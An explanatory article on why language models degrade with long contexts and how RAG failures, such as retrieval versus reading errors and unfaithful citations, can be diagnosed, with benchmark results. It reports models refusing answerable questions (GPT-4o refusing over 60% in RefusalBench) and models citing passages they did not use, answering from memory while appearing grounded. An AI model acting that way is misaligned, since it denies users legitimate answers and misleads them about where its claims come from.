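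Distance doesn't fully explain the problem, though. Du and colleagues put the facts right next to the question and 30,000 unmasked spaces in front of both, and Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. Because the spaces were unmasked, they could take up attention. Diluted attention and distance may each do harm without the other.

The stronger models in the study did much better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths, 1 on general knowledge and none on simple sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school maths and lost 3.9 on general knowledge. All these models are now old, and the best current ones may lose even less. The experiments show that length alone can do harm, but they are a poor guide to how much harm it does today.

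#### Position encoding and training

The masking experiment suggests that position encoding may be a cause. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so a model needs an extra signal for each token's position. The most common method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates the numbers that represent a token by an angle that depends on its position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them and tends to be lower at long distances, which favours recent text. Very long distances can also produce combinations of angles that were rare in training.

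Changing the position encoding helps. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a method that raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on NoLiMa from 28.5% to 46.1%. At 32,000 tokens, the score rose from 17.2% to 29.1%, still below the unmodified model's 36.7% at 4,000 tokens. Position encoding therefore seems to be one cause of the decline with length, but not the only one.

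Models may favour the beginning of a document for a different reason, which is that they tend to give the first few tokens of any text a great deal of attention, even when those tokens carry no useful meaning. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises research that links these "attention sinks" to the U-shaped curve.

Training data may also contribute. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) argues that ordinary training on long texts doesn't teach a model that any part of a text might matter. The researchers generated questions about details in passages of about 128 tokens, which they placed anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Training Mistral 7B on these questions greatly reduced its tendency to miss information in the middle of a text. This shows that training can reduce the problem, but it doesn't establish what caused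 it. Instruction tuning can't be the only cause, since Liu and colleagues found the same U-shape in base models.

### How well do current models do?

Developers often advertise a model's context window, and a million tokens, the size of Claude Fable 5.2's window according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, is now common. But window size is only a measure of how much text fits, and the usual demonstration that a model can use that text is weak.

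The "needle in a haystack" test hides a sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. Suppose someone inserts a line about the best sandwich in San Francisco into a million tokens of company policies, then asks where to find the best sandwich. Nothing else in the text mentions sandwiches. If the line scores 15 points above everything else, the attention formula gives it a weight of 0.77, even among a million other tokens. Now suppose seven other lines recommend sandwiches in other cities and get the same score. The right line's weight falls to 0.12. The text is hardly any longer, but the model has to use other clues to tell the eight lines apart.

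A model can therefore get a perfect score on the first task and still confuse clause 4.2 with clause 7.3. Chroma's *Context Rot* makes a similar point with tests of 18 models from around 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Models with near-perfect scores on the hidden-sentence test became less reliable on other simple tasks as the input grew. (Chroma sells a database for retrieval systems, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.)

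MRCR is a harder test, and it has several similar items. It uses a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request again and again, for instance for eight poems on one subject. The model must then reproduce a particular one, such as the third. These are published scores with eight items:

| Model | Tokens in the conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 1 million | 24.5% |
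| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1 million | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 1 million | 76% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 256,000 to 512,000 | 98.5% |

*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives the figures for Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Those for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come from the software company CodingFleet, and the last is from AnotherWrapper's *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)*. CodingFleet also lists scores of 96% for GPT-5.5 and 99% for Gemini 3 at a million tokens with only one item. With eight items, the same generation of Gemini failed three times out of four.

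The table is a rough guide rather than a ranking, because Muse Spark's conversations were about half as long as the others and the scores may come from different set-ups. Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, complained that developers published results on some tests but nobody had thoroughly evaluated recent models, and they started a leaderboard that gives every model the same tasks. Newer models also don't always score higher, since Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as its predecessor.

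Still, the strongest models of late 2026 have probably come close to solving this particular test at moderate lengths. Muse Spark's score suggests this, and when GPT-6 Astra appeared, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long contexts.

There is less evidence about questions that require reasoning. MRCR tests whether a model can find and copy an item, while a user may want to know which of 40 clauses applies to a part-time employee who moved from Dublin to Lisbon in June. NoLiMa is somewhat closer to that kind of question, but the newest models in its own results date from mid-2025. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa for texts of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the supporting sentence, so a lucky guess doesn't count as success.

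### Which remedies work?

#### Moving the important passages

If a model uses the beginning and end of its context best, a system can put the most promising passages there. The most this can gain is the difference in performance between the best and worst positions. That gap was more than 20 points for GPT-3.5 in 2023, but about two points for GPT-5.2 with 20 documents that were easy to tell apart.

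The best place also depends on the model and the task. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that relevant passages helped most near the end, whereas the models choosing among 160 candidates favoured the front. The system must also identify the promising passages before it can place them, and a ranking good enough for that may be good enough to leave most of the others out.

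An easy alternative is to put the question both before and after the text. When Liu and colleagues did this, models became almost perfect at looking up codes, but their results with Wikipedia passages hardly changed.

#### Instructions and reasoning

A prompt alone doesn't seem to help a small model ignore distractors. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), prompting lowered the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.7% with one kind of distractor and by 6.2% with another. Accuracy also fell when Gao and colleagues changed the attention formula to give the highest scores even more weight, apparently because the model had learned to work with the original formula.

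Letting the model reason is more promising. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions that DeepSeek V3.2 answered better with reasoning than without. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to sort out conflicting documents, and in 28% it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one. Reasoning lets the model compare two clauses before answering, as the leave question requires, but it uses more tokens and slows the reply.

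#### Quoting before answering

Du and colleagues propose a remedy with two steps:

1. Ask the model to copy out everything in the long text that bears on the question.
2. Start a new prompt that contains only those quotations and the question, and have the model answer from them.

The second step matters because it removes the long text. With Mistral 7B and school maths problems, the method had these results:

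| Tokens of irrelevant text | Answering directly | Quoting first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

Quoting helped even when there was no irrelevant text, so some of the gain has nothing to do with length. But most of the gain disappears when there is no irrelevant text, so most of it evidently came from shortening the context.

The gains were much smaller for GPT-4o on questions about collections of documents. On the harder of two sets, its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On the easier set it didn't change at 128,000 tokens.

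Quoting can also make answers worse. If the model copies clause 4.2 but not clause 4.3, the second prompt contains no deadline, and the answer will almost certainly omit the deadline too. Du and colleagues found that smaller models did worse on the document questions with this method because they failed to quote the right evidence. Many prompts ask for quotations and an answer in a single reply. The reader can then check the quotations, but the long text stays in the context, so these figures don't show how well the single-reply version works.

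#### Supplying fewer passages

Sending less text reduces dilution, distance and competition at once, often with little loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that giving models 50 passages instead of 20 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 1 point for Claude 1.3. In *UNREAL* (2026), a model did better with selected passages than with the full text, however many passages the researchers selected.

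Gao and colleagues found that removing similar passages helps little more than removing random ones until nearly all the similar ones are gone. They started with contexts of 131,000 tokens and removed either similar or random passages. Accuracy rose by about the same amount both ways down to 47,000 tokens, so the benefit came from the shorter context. Removing similar passages was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the distractors.

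A system that shortens the context has to drop whole passages, or at least whole sentences, rather than individual words. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reports that LLMLingua-2, a tool that deletes words it rates as unimportant, cut the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on a set of document questions from 79.6% to 51.0%. In a leave policy, deleting a short word such as "not" or "only" could reverse a rule.

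A model can also be given too few passages. Questions that combine several facts need several passages, and *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that answers improved with each relevant passage. It also found that a single distractor lowered answer quality by about 14% on questions that combined three or four facts. For the leave question, two clauses would be enough if the search finds the right two. If it returns only clause 7.3, the model can't make up for the missing clause by reading carefully.

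## How can a retrieval error be told apart from a reading error?

If an answer about carrying over leave omits the deadline, the search may not have supplied clause 4.3, which is a retrieval error, or the model may have received the clause and left the deadline out, which is a reading error. The employee sees the same answer either way, but a retrieval error calls for a better search and a reading error for a better model or prompt.

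### Where a claim can get lost

Take again the leave policy with clause 4.4, where a full answer needs four claims: the two limits, the deadline and the expiry date. Each step of a RAG system can lose one of them without adding anything false:

1. When the system splits the policy, clause 4.4 may become a passage of its own that reads "Days carried over expire on 31 March". It no longer mentions annual leave, so it looks less relevant to the question.
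2. The search may prefer clauses on study leave and sick leave to clause 4.3, because the employee didn't ask about requests or deadlines.
3. The search may find clause 4.3, but the ranking model puts it sixth and the system passes on only five passages.
4. The model may receive clause 4.3 and not mention the deadline.

Leung and colleagues found examples in the system they built. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system cited the country's location, climate and topography. The reference answer was that the Philippines faces the Pacific Ocean, where 60% of the world's typhoons form. The search missed the passage with that fact because it referred only to "the country". When asked what sentences two defendants received, the system gave only one, because the search had found passages about both cases but not the second defendant's sentence. A third error occurred when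 the model wrote its answer. Asked for the facts of a crime, it reported the verdict and the life sentence, but not that the defendant had tampered with her business partner's brakes.

They sort such errors into 16 classes by the step that caused them. The shares below come from an automatic classifier, which they ran on 832 answers that a model had marked as incorrect:

| Step | Error classes | Share |
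|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Passages too small; passages too large; a passage cut off from the text that explains it | 28.7% |
| Searching | Relevant passages missed; only loosely related passages found; keywords matched but not the meaning | 31.5% |
| Ranking | A needed passage ranked too low; an irrelevant one ranked too high | 7.1% |
| Writing | Failure to abstain; invented content; reliance on parametric memory; incomplete answer; misreading; answer to a different question; wrong order of events; wrong numbers | 32.7% |

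(The paper prints 29.7% for splitting, but its own counts give 28.7%.)

About two thirds of the errors therefore arose before the model began to write. The researchers then split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model. Errors from the first three steps fell from 560 to 246, but writing errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288, and incomplete answers from 17 to 26. Improving the search can reveal reading errors that missing passages had hidden, since some questions that had failed for lack of a passage presumably failed again because the model misread it.

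An earlier paper, *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024), lists seven failures, drawing on three systems for research, teaching and biomedicine. In three of them, the evidence never reaches the model because the collection doesn't contain the answer, the search ranks it too low, or the system drops it while assembling the context. In the other four, the model fails to extract the answer, ignores the requested format, gives the wrong level of detail, or leaves out information that was in the context. Leung and colleagues add errors of splitting but exclude gaps in the collection. Those gaps still matter to a developer, because a search can't find a deadline that is missing from the policy.

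### Counting the losses

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, measure searching and reading separately. A model divides the reference answer into claims, then checks whether each claim appears in the retrieved passages and in the system's answer. Three of their measures are

$$\text{context precision} = \frac{\text{passages with at least one reference claim}}{\text{all retrieved passages}}$$

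$$\text{claim recall} = \frac{\text{reference claims in the passages}}{\text{all reference claims}}$$

$$\text{context utilization} = \frac{\text{reference claims in both the passages and the answer}}{\text{reference claims in the passages}}$$

Suppose the search returns five passages: clauses 4.2 and 4.3, clause 7.3 on study leave, and two clauses on sick leave. The model answers with only the two limits.

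| Reference claim | In the passages? | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Irish limit | Yes | Yes |
| Portuguese limit | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline | Yes | No |
| Expiry date | No | No |

Context precision is 2/5, claim recall is 3/4 and context utilization is 2/3. The answer contains two of the four claims, so its own recall is 1/2. The search didn't retrieve the expiry date, and the model left out the deadline even though it had been retrieved.

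If the model adds no reference claims from parametric memory, the recall of the answer is the product of the other two figures:

$$\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Perfect search with the same utilization would raise the answer's recall to 2/3, and perfect reading of the same passages would raise it to 3/4. Context precision isn't part of the product, but a low value means the context may be full of distractors. Ru and colleagues calculate it by counting passages rather than claims, because even the best passage usually contains some text that the question doesn't call for.

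They tested eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten subject areas. With GPT-4 and the better of two search methods, claim recall was 83.5% and utilization 60.4%. So the search missed about 17% of the claims, and the model left out another 33%, about twice as many, even though it had received them. The better search method raised claim recall by 9.5 percentage points but barely changed GPT-4's utilization.

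Those models date from 2024 or earlier. The reading loss may also be exaggerated, because GPT-4 had expanded short human answers into long reference answers for most subject areas, and some of the missing claims may have been padding.

Changing the prompt shows how hard it is to avoid both omission and padding. When Ru and colleagues told the models to use all the relevant information and ignore the rest, utilization rose from 59.2% to 63.7%. But the share of the answers' claims that came from the passages and weren't in the reference answer also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%. The researchers call such claims incorrect, although a true remark about study leave would count as one if the reference answer left it out.

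### Could the passages answer the question at all?

Claim recall requires a reference answer, which a company doesn't have for new customer questions. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that needs only the question and the passages. The context is sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

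A sufficient context can still be wrong or incomplete. The employee asked only how many days they can carry over, so last year's leave policy would count as sufficient, and so would clause 4.2 alone. The test therefore detects a search that failed outright, but not one that left out the deadline.

A model can apply the test fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, compared with 81% for a program that just looked for the reference answer in the passages. The researchers then gave models the same questions and passages, with these results:

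| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: correct | 84.1% | 82.5% | 85.7% |
| Sufficient: abstained | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| Sufficient: wrong | 14.3% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Insufficient: correct | 9.6% | 23.1% | 9.6% |
| Insufficient: abstained | 50.0% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Insufficient: wrong | 40.4% | 15.4% | 36.5% |

Most wrong answers from sufficient passages are reading errors. When the passages are insufficient, the search has already failed, and answering anyway makes the failure worse. Having any passages seems to make a model more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages but only 52% with them.

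A correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked. On larger public question sets, the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time even when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Sometimes they knew the answer from training or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. In other cases the passages supplied some of the facts needed and the model knew the rest.

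*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models, the newest from mid-2025. It took questions that the leading models could answer and damaged the question or its passages, for instance by removing a key fact or adding a contradiction. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also identified the right reason. The highest rate of correct refusals was 73.0% with one document and only 47.4% with several.

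Some models refused too readily. GPT-4o rarely missed a case that called for refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions had slight flaws that a competent reader could resolve. A developer who sees "I don't have enough information" therefore can't assume that the search failed.

### When should a model fall back on what it knows?

Many company assistants have instructions to answer only from the supplied documents. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested how strictly a small Llama model follows such an instruction. The prompt told it to reply "Not enough information" if the passages didn't contain the answer. There were 37 different questions, mostly about well-known facts, and some appeared more than once, which made 147 runs for each condition:

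| What the model received | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No passages, and an instruction to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| The passages that the search found | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but off-topic passages | 0% | 100% |

The model abstained in all 147 runs with off-topic passages, although it knew most of the answers. Passages from the ordinary search also made its answers worse on some questions. For example, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team without passages, but replied that it didn't have enough information when given the search results.

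The evidence supports only the claim that this model followed its instruction, which is narrower than Fasolino's conclusion that the context replaces the model's own knowledge. No run combined off-topic passages with permission to use memory, so the test doesn't show what effect the passages have by themselves. Off-topic passages are also easy to recognise. Joren and colleagues used passages closely related to the question, which may be one reason their models so often answered when they should have abstained. For the leave assistant, the difficult case is receiving clause 7.3 without clause 4.2.

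Abstaining is right for the leave question. The model can't have learned a private company's rules in training, so any number from memory would be a guess based on other companies. Abstaining is also right when the reader has to be able to check the source, as in much legal and medical work. For a question about Kaepernick's team, abstaining only withholds a correct answer.

As a compromise, the system can tell the user that the documents don't contain the answer, then give one from general knowledge, labelled as such. This risks more errors. When Fasolino told the model to use its own knowledge, it never abstained, and 16.3% of its answers weren't correct. Joren and colleagues suggest letting the developer choose how cautious the system should be. They combine the sufficiency test with the model's stated confidence and have the system abstain below a chosen threshold. For the same proportion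 of questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone.

An assistant can answer part of a question and say what it couldn't find. For example, if the search finds the limits but no deadline, the assistant can give the limits and say that it found no deadline. A prompt that allows only a full answer or "Not enough information" may discourage partial answers.

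### How far do LLM judges agree with people?

Claim recall and utilization are only as accurate as the model that decides whether a text contains a claim. Two studies compared GPT-4o with human assessors at TREC, a series of evaluations of search systems.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared human and GPT-4o judgments of whether a passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all. The labels matched 56% of the time when people judged from scratch and 72% when people saw GPT-4o's label first, though the agreement in the second case is less independent. Among the pairs that people judged from scratch, they found no support in 35% and GPT-4o found none in 18%.

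The human assessors were sometimes wrong. Another person rechecked 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessor disagreed, and sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the assessor about a third of the time. Some assessors had overlooked statements in the middle of a passage.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) checked which of the needed facts each answer contained. GPT-4o's scores ranked whole systems much as human scores did, but the two didn't agree closely enough on individual questions for GPT-4o to diagnose failures reliably. GPT-4o was stricter than the human assessors in this study.

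If GPT-4o found claims too easily in the passages and also missed claims in the answer, the two errors would add up. The first makes claim recall too high and the second makes utilization too low, so both shift the blame from the search to the model. Suppose one of the sick-leave clauses also mentions 31 March, and GPT-4o takes it for the expiry date of annual leave. Claim recall rises from 3/4 to 4/4 and utilization falls from 2/3 to 2/4, so the entire loss looks like a reading error. The answer's recall is still 1/2, so the overall score doesn't reveal the mistake.

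RAGChecker's own validation doesn't settle whether its metrics can tell the two errors apart. Its scores correlated at 0.62 with people's overall preferences between answers, not far below the 0.70 between two people. But the people compared whole answers, and nobody checked the claim recall or utilization figures against human judgement.

Assigning each failure to a single step is even harder. Leung and colleagues' classifier first checks whether enough of the needed passages reached the model. If they did, it attributes the failure to the writing step. If not, it checks whether the ranking step dropped them, and then tries to distinguish errors in splitting the text from errors in searching it. Its labels matched the researchers' on the step in 57.8% of 377 cases, and on the exact class of error in 40.3%.

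Their counts imply 76% agreement on the simpler question of whether the error arose in the writing or in an earlier step. Always choosing an earlier step would have given 75% agreement but found none of the 93 writing errors, whereas the classifier found 62. The shares in the table of error classes are therefore rough.

Such classifiers also examine only answers already marked wrong, so they tend to overlook the failures that matter here and may never diagnose an answer that is true but incomplete. *RAGExplorer* (2026) sets correct answers aside at the start. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) examines only answers that fail to match the reference, and attributes the error to reasoning if the evidence was sufficient and to retrieval if it wasn't.

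RAGExplorer also assigns each wrong answer one main cause. It counts a search as successful if it retrieves at least 70% of the evidence, because systems can often answer from part of it. By that standard, the search in the leave example would pass with three of the four claims, and nobody would look for the missing expiry date.

A more direct check is to repair one step and run the question again. A developer can add clause 4.4 to the five passages and see whether the expiry date appears in the answer. If it does, the search caused the error. The developer should leave the other passages in place, because removing them would also remove the distractors, which might fix a reading error too.

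Telling a retrieval error from a reading error becomes less reliable when a system searches several times and each result shapes the next search. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted a fault in one of three searches, let Claude Haiku 4.5 continue, and examined the runs that ended in a wrong answer. When the fault was in the second or third search, an LLM judge and a repair test each identified the faulty search in only 25% to 48% of cases, even though both were given the correct final answer. A simpler method found 91% of the faults in the first search and none of the later ones, because it picked the first search almost every time.

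## Can a correct answer rest on the wrong source?

An employee who reads "up to five days if you work in Ireland (see clause 7.3)" has the right number but can't confirm it. The mistake is harder to notice if the assistant takes the number from clause 7.3 but cites clause 4.2. The employee who opens clause 4.2 finds the correct rule, and nothing in the answer shows that the assistant relied on a different one.

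Describing such cases takes separate words for truth, support and faithfulness. A claim is supported if the cited passage states or implies it. A citation is faithful if the passage supports the claim and the model also used that passage in making it. Here are four answers to an employee in Ireland, supposing that last year's limit was four days:

| Answer and citation | What the model used | True? | Supported? | Faithful? |
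|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five days (clause 4.2) | Clause 4.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Five days (clause 4.2) | Clause 7.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Five days (clause 7.3) | Clause 7.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Four days (clause 4.2 of last year's policy) | Last year's clause 4.2 | No | Yes | Yes |

The answer that cites clause 7.3 shows where the number came from, but the citation isn't faithful because a rule about study leave doesn't support a claim about annual leave. The answer from last year's policy shows that a faithful citation doesn't guarantee that a claim is true.

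If the question is about a public fact, the model may also have used no passage at all. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model naming the capital of Germany. If one document says that the capital is Berlin and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife, the model can write "Berlin" from parametric memory and then cite the first document because it agrees. The paper calls this post-rationalisation. The result is identical to that of a model that relied on the document.

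Some systems make this unavoidable because they write the answer first and look for passages to cite afterwards. Others have the model write the citations along with the answer, which allows the citations to be faithful but doesn't ensure it.

### Citations that follow matching words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. From each answer they took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it into a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone is not evidence, so a model that cites only what it relied on should ignore it.

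Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked the document at random. The figure was 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when it had cited the document for something else.

This is good evidence that matching words make the model more likely to cite a document, but much weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because the passage the model originally cited was still in the context. The model could have read the answer there and then cited the altered document as well. The figure in the paper's abstract, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, comes from documents altered to provoke the error, so it shouldn't be read as a rate for ordinary use.

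### Changing a fact in the documents

A more direct way to find out whether a model relied on a passage is to change what the passage says. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, call their version counterfactual value substitution:

1. Ask a question, supply five retrieved passages and record the answer.
2. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
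3. Replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and ask again.

If the model gives the false number, it used the passages, but if it gives the original, it used its memory, since the passages no longer contain the original. For example, the researchers changed 1977 to 1952 in passages about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*. A Qwen model still dated the film to 1977 and cited three of the passages. When they changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967.

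The researchers put 800 factual questions to each of six models. They set aside the cases in which the model gave neither number, which were about a fifth of the total. These are the results for the rest:

| Model | Answers from memory | Of those, answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 36 of 38 |
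| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages (93% to 98%). So a citation is almost no evidence that the model used the passage. The two smallest models left out citations much more often for both kinds of claim.

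Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, presumably because a larger model has learned more facts it can repeat. Most of the evidence for this trend comes from comparing the two smallest models with the largest, because the rates for the three biggest are close enough that chance could explain their order. Training seems to matter at least as much as size, since Llama's rate is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

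All six are small models that anyone can download, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. This experiment can't show whether the trend continues in the leading commercial models, which are far bigger. But the substitution test needs only a model's answers, so a company can run it on whichever assistant it uses.

#### What the rates depend on

The rates in the table come from changing years by 18 to 40. When the researchers changed them by only two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6% for the 7B Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14B one. With changes of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. A model that reasonably rejects an absurd date might have relied on the passage if the date had been plausible. The figures for small changes are therefore better estimates, although they cover only two models.

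An earlier version of the test gave much higher rates because it changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might say 2029 in its text, and a model that read 2016 in the heading would be counted as having used its memory. The researchers discovered this when people who couldn't see the automatic labels disagreed with 18 of 97, 15 of them because of the unchanged titles. Correcting the error cut the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7B Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Anyone who repeats the test has to change the value everywhere the model could read it, which for a leave policy would include the table of contents and any summary.

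The largest model, the 14B Qwen, sometimes warned that the altered value might be wrong. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. It added such a warning in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total. The 7B version did so once and the smaller ones never. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages because they report the false value. Excluding them would raise the model's rate of answering from memory from 13.3% to 20%. This may be the best kind of response for a reader, because it reports what the document says and gives a reason to doubt it.

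#### Why a support check misses these claims

The usual way to check citations is to have a model judge whether the cited passage implies the claim. In ordinary use this can't reveal post-rationalisation, where a model produces an answer without using the passage and then cites it, because the passage supports the claim either way.

Abbas and colleagues use the AUROC to measure how well such a check separates the two kinds of claim. It is the same measure as the AUC in the study of readers' trust, and here it is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Suppose a detector gives two claims from memory scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two claims from the passages scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The claim from memory has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

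The support check scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, no better than guessing (0.5). Three other checking models did about as badly.

Abbas and colleagues take this as confirmation that post-rationalised citations pass the check because they agree with the claim. The argument is sound for ordinary documents, but the experiment doesn't really test it, because the check used altered passages that contradicted the claims from memory. With the 7B Qwen model, the cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. A program that searched for the number would have told the two groups apart almost perfectly. The low scores therefore show that these checking models fail to detect a wrong year. A better checker could fix that weakness, but it still couldn't detect post-rationalisation by comparing a claim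 with an unaltered passage that agrees with it.

A more promising detector compares the model's confidence in the number with and without the passages. If the passages make little difference, the number probably came from the model's memory. This detector's average AUROC was 0.79, but it still isn't accurate enough to use. Claims from memory are rare, and at best 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory.

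It also measures what the model knows rather than which source it used. The 7B Qwen model could produce the number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of those. Knowing a fact did make the model more likely to answer from memory.

### Removing a passage

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, change a whole passage at a time. They gave models five passages and asked for a short answer, a level of confidence and a list of the passages used. Then they picked one passage, preferably one that the model had listed and that contained real evidence, and repeated the question after removing it, replacing it with an unhelpful passage or adding a second copy. The questions required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. These are the shares of correct answers:

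| | Qwen3 8B (200 questions) | GPT-5.2 (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 58.5% | 69% |
| One passage duplicated | 58.5% | 67% |
| One passage removed | 28.5% | 48% |
| One passage replaced | 27.0% | 49% |

In a separate run with no passages, Qwen got 22% right. Its answers therefore depended heavily on the documents, and a single passage accounted for most of the benefit. GPT-5.2 lost less, perhaps because it answered more questions from memory or made better use of the other four passages. It is unclear which, because GPT-5.2 was not tested without passages.

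Testing by removal can also make a useful passage look unused. For 51 questions, Jain and Vedam removed each of two supporting passages separately and then both together. In seven cases, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both made the answer fail. A developer who tested one passage at a time would have concluded that the model needed neither.

The leave policy shows why changing a value can be more informative than removing it. If a developer removes clause 4.2 and the assistant still says "five days", it may have used clause 4.2 when it was available and taken the number from clause 7.3 only after the removal. If the developer instead changes the limit in clause 4.2 to six days, leaves clause 7.3 alone and still gets "five", the assistant is evidently not relying on clause 4.2. Removal can be used to test more answers, though. Abbas and colleagues found a number they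 could change in about 70% of answers to factual questions, but in only 16.5% of long explanations.

A model's own list of sources isn't a reliable substitute for either test. When Jain and Vedam added a copy of a passage, Qwen's accuracy didn't change, but its list of sources changed slightly.

### Citations in legal research tools

Lawyers need reliable citations, and companies that sell legal research tools have advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in the spring of 2024. They put 202 questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which had no documents to search, and graded the answers by hand.

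A correct answer is misgrounded if it cites a source that doesn't support it. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is correct and supported. If the same answer cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it would still be correct but would be misgrounded. The answer "No" would be false regardless of the source cited.

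The study's best-known figures count both false and misgrounded answers as "hallucinations". By that definition, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in 17% of their answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33% and GPT-4 in 43%. The researchers graded citations only for correct answers, and they counted an answer with any false statement as incorrect. Misgrounded answers therefore make up some of the 17% to 33%, but the published tables don't show how much.

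Most of the examples the researchers print are false statements. For example, Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching cars as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overturned it. Such examples show that a false claim can carry a real, relevant citation, but they don't show how often a true claim has the wrong source.

The researchers' standard for support is also stricter than the usual one. A case can match the answer's claim exactly and still not count as support, because a later court overruled it or it applies in another jurisdiction. A program that only compares the claim with the cited text would accept it. Deciding whether the case still has authority takes legal knowledge and often a second source.

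One Westlaw answer had the opposite fault, a claim with no citation. It described an exception to a rule in words that appeared in a Missouri case in the search results, but a higher court had overruled that case on the point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and suppressed those to overruled cases, which would have hidden the sources of the statements that most needed checking.

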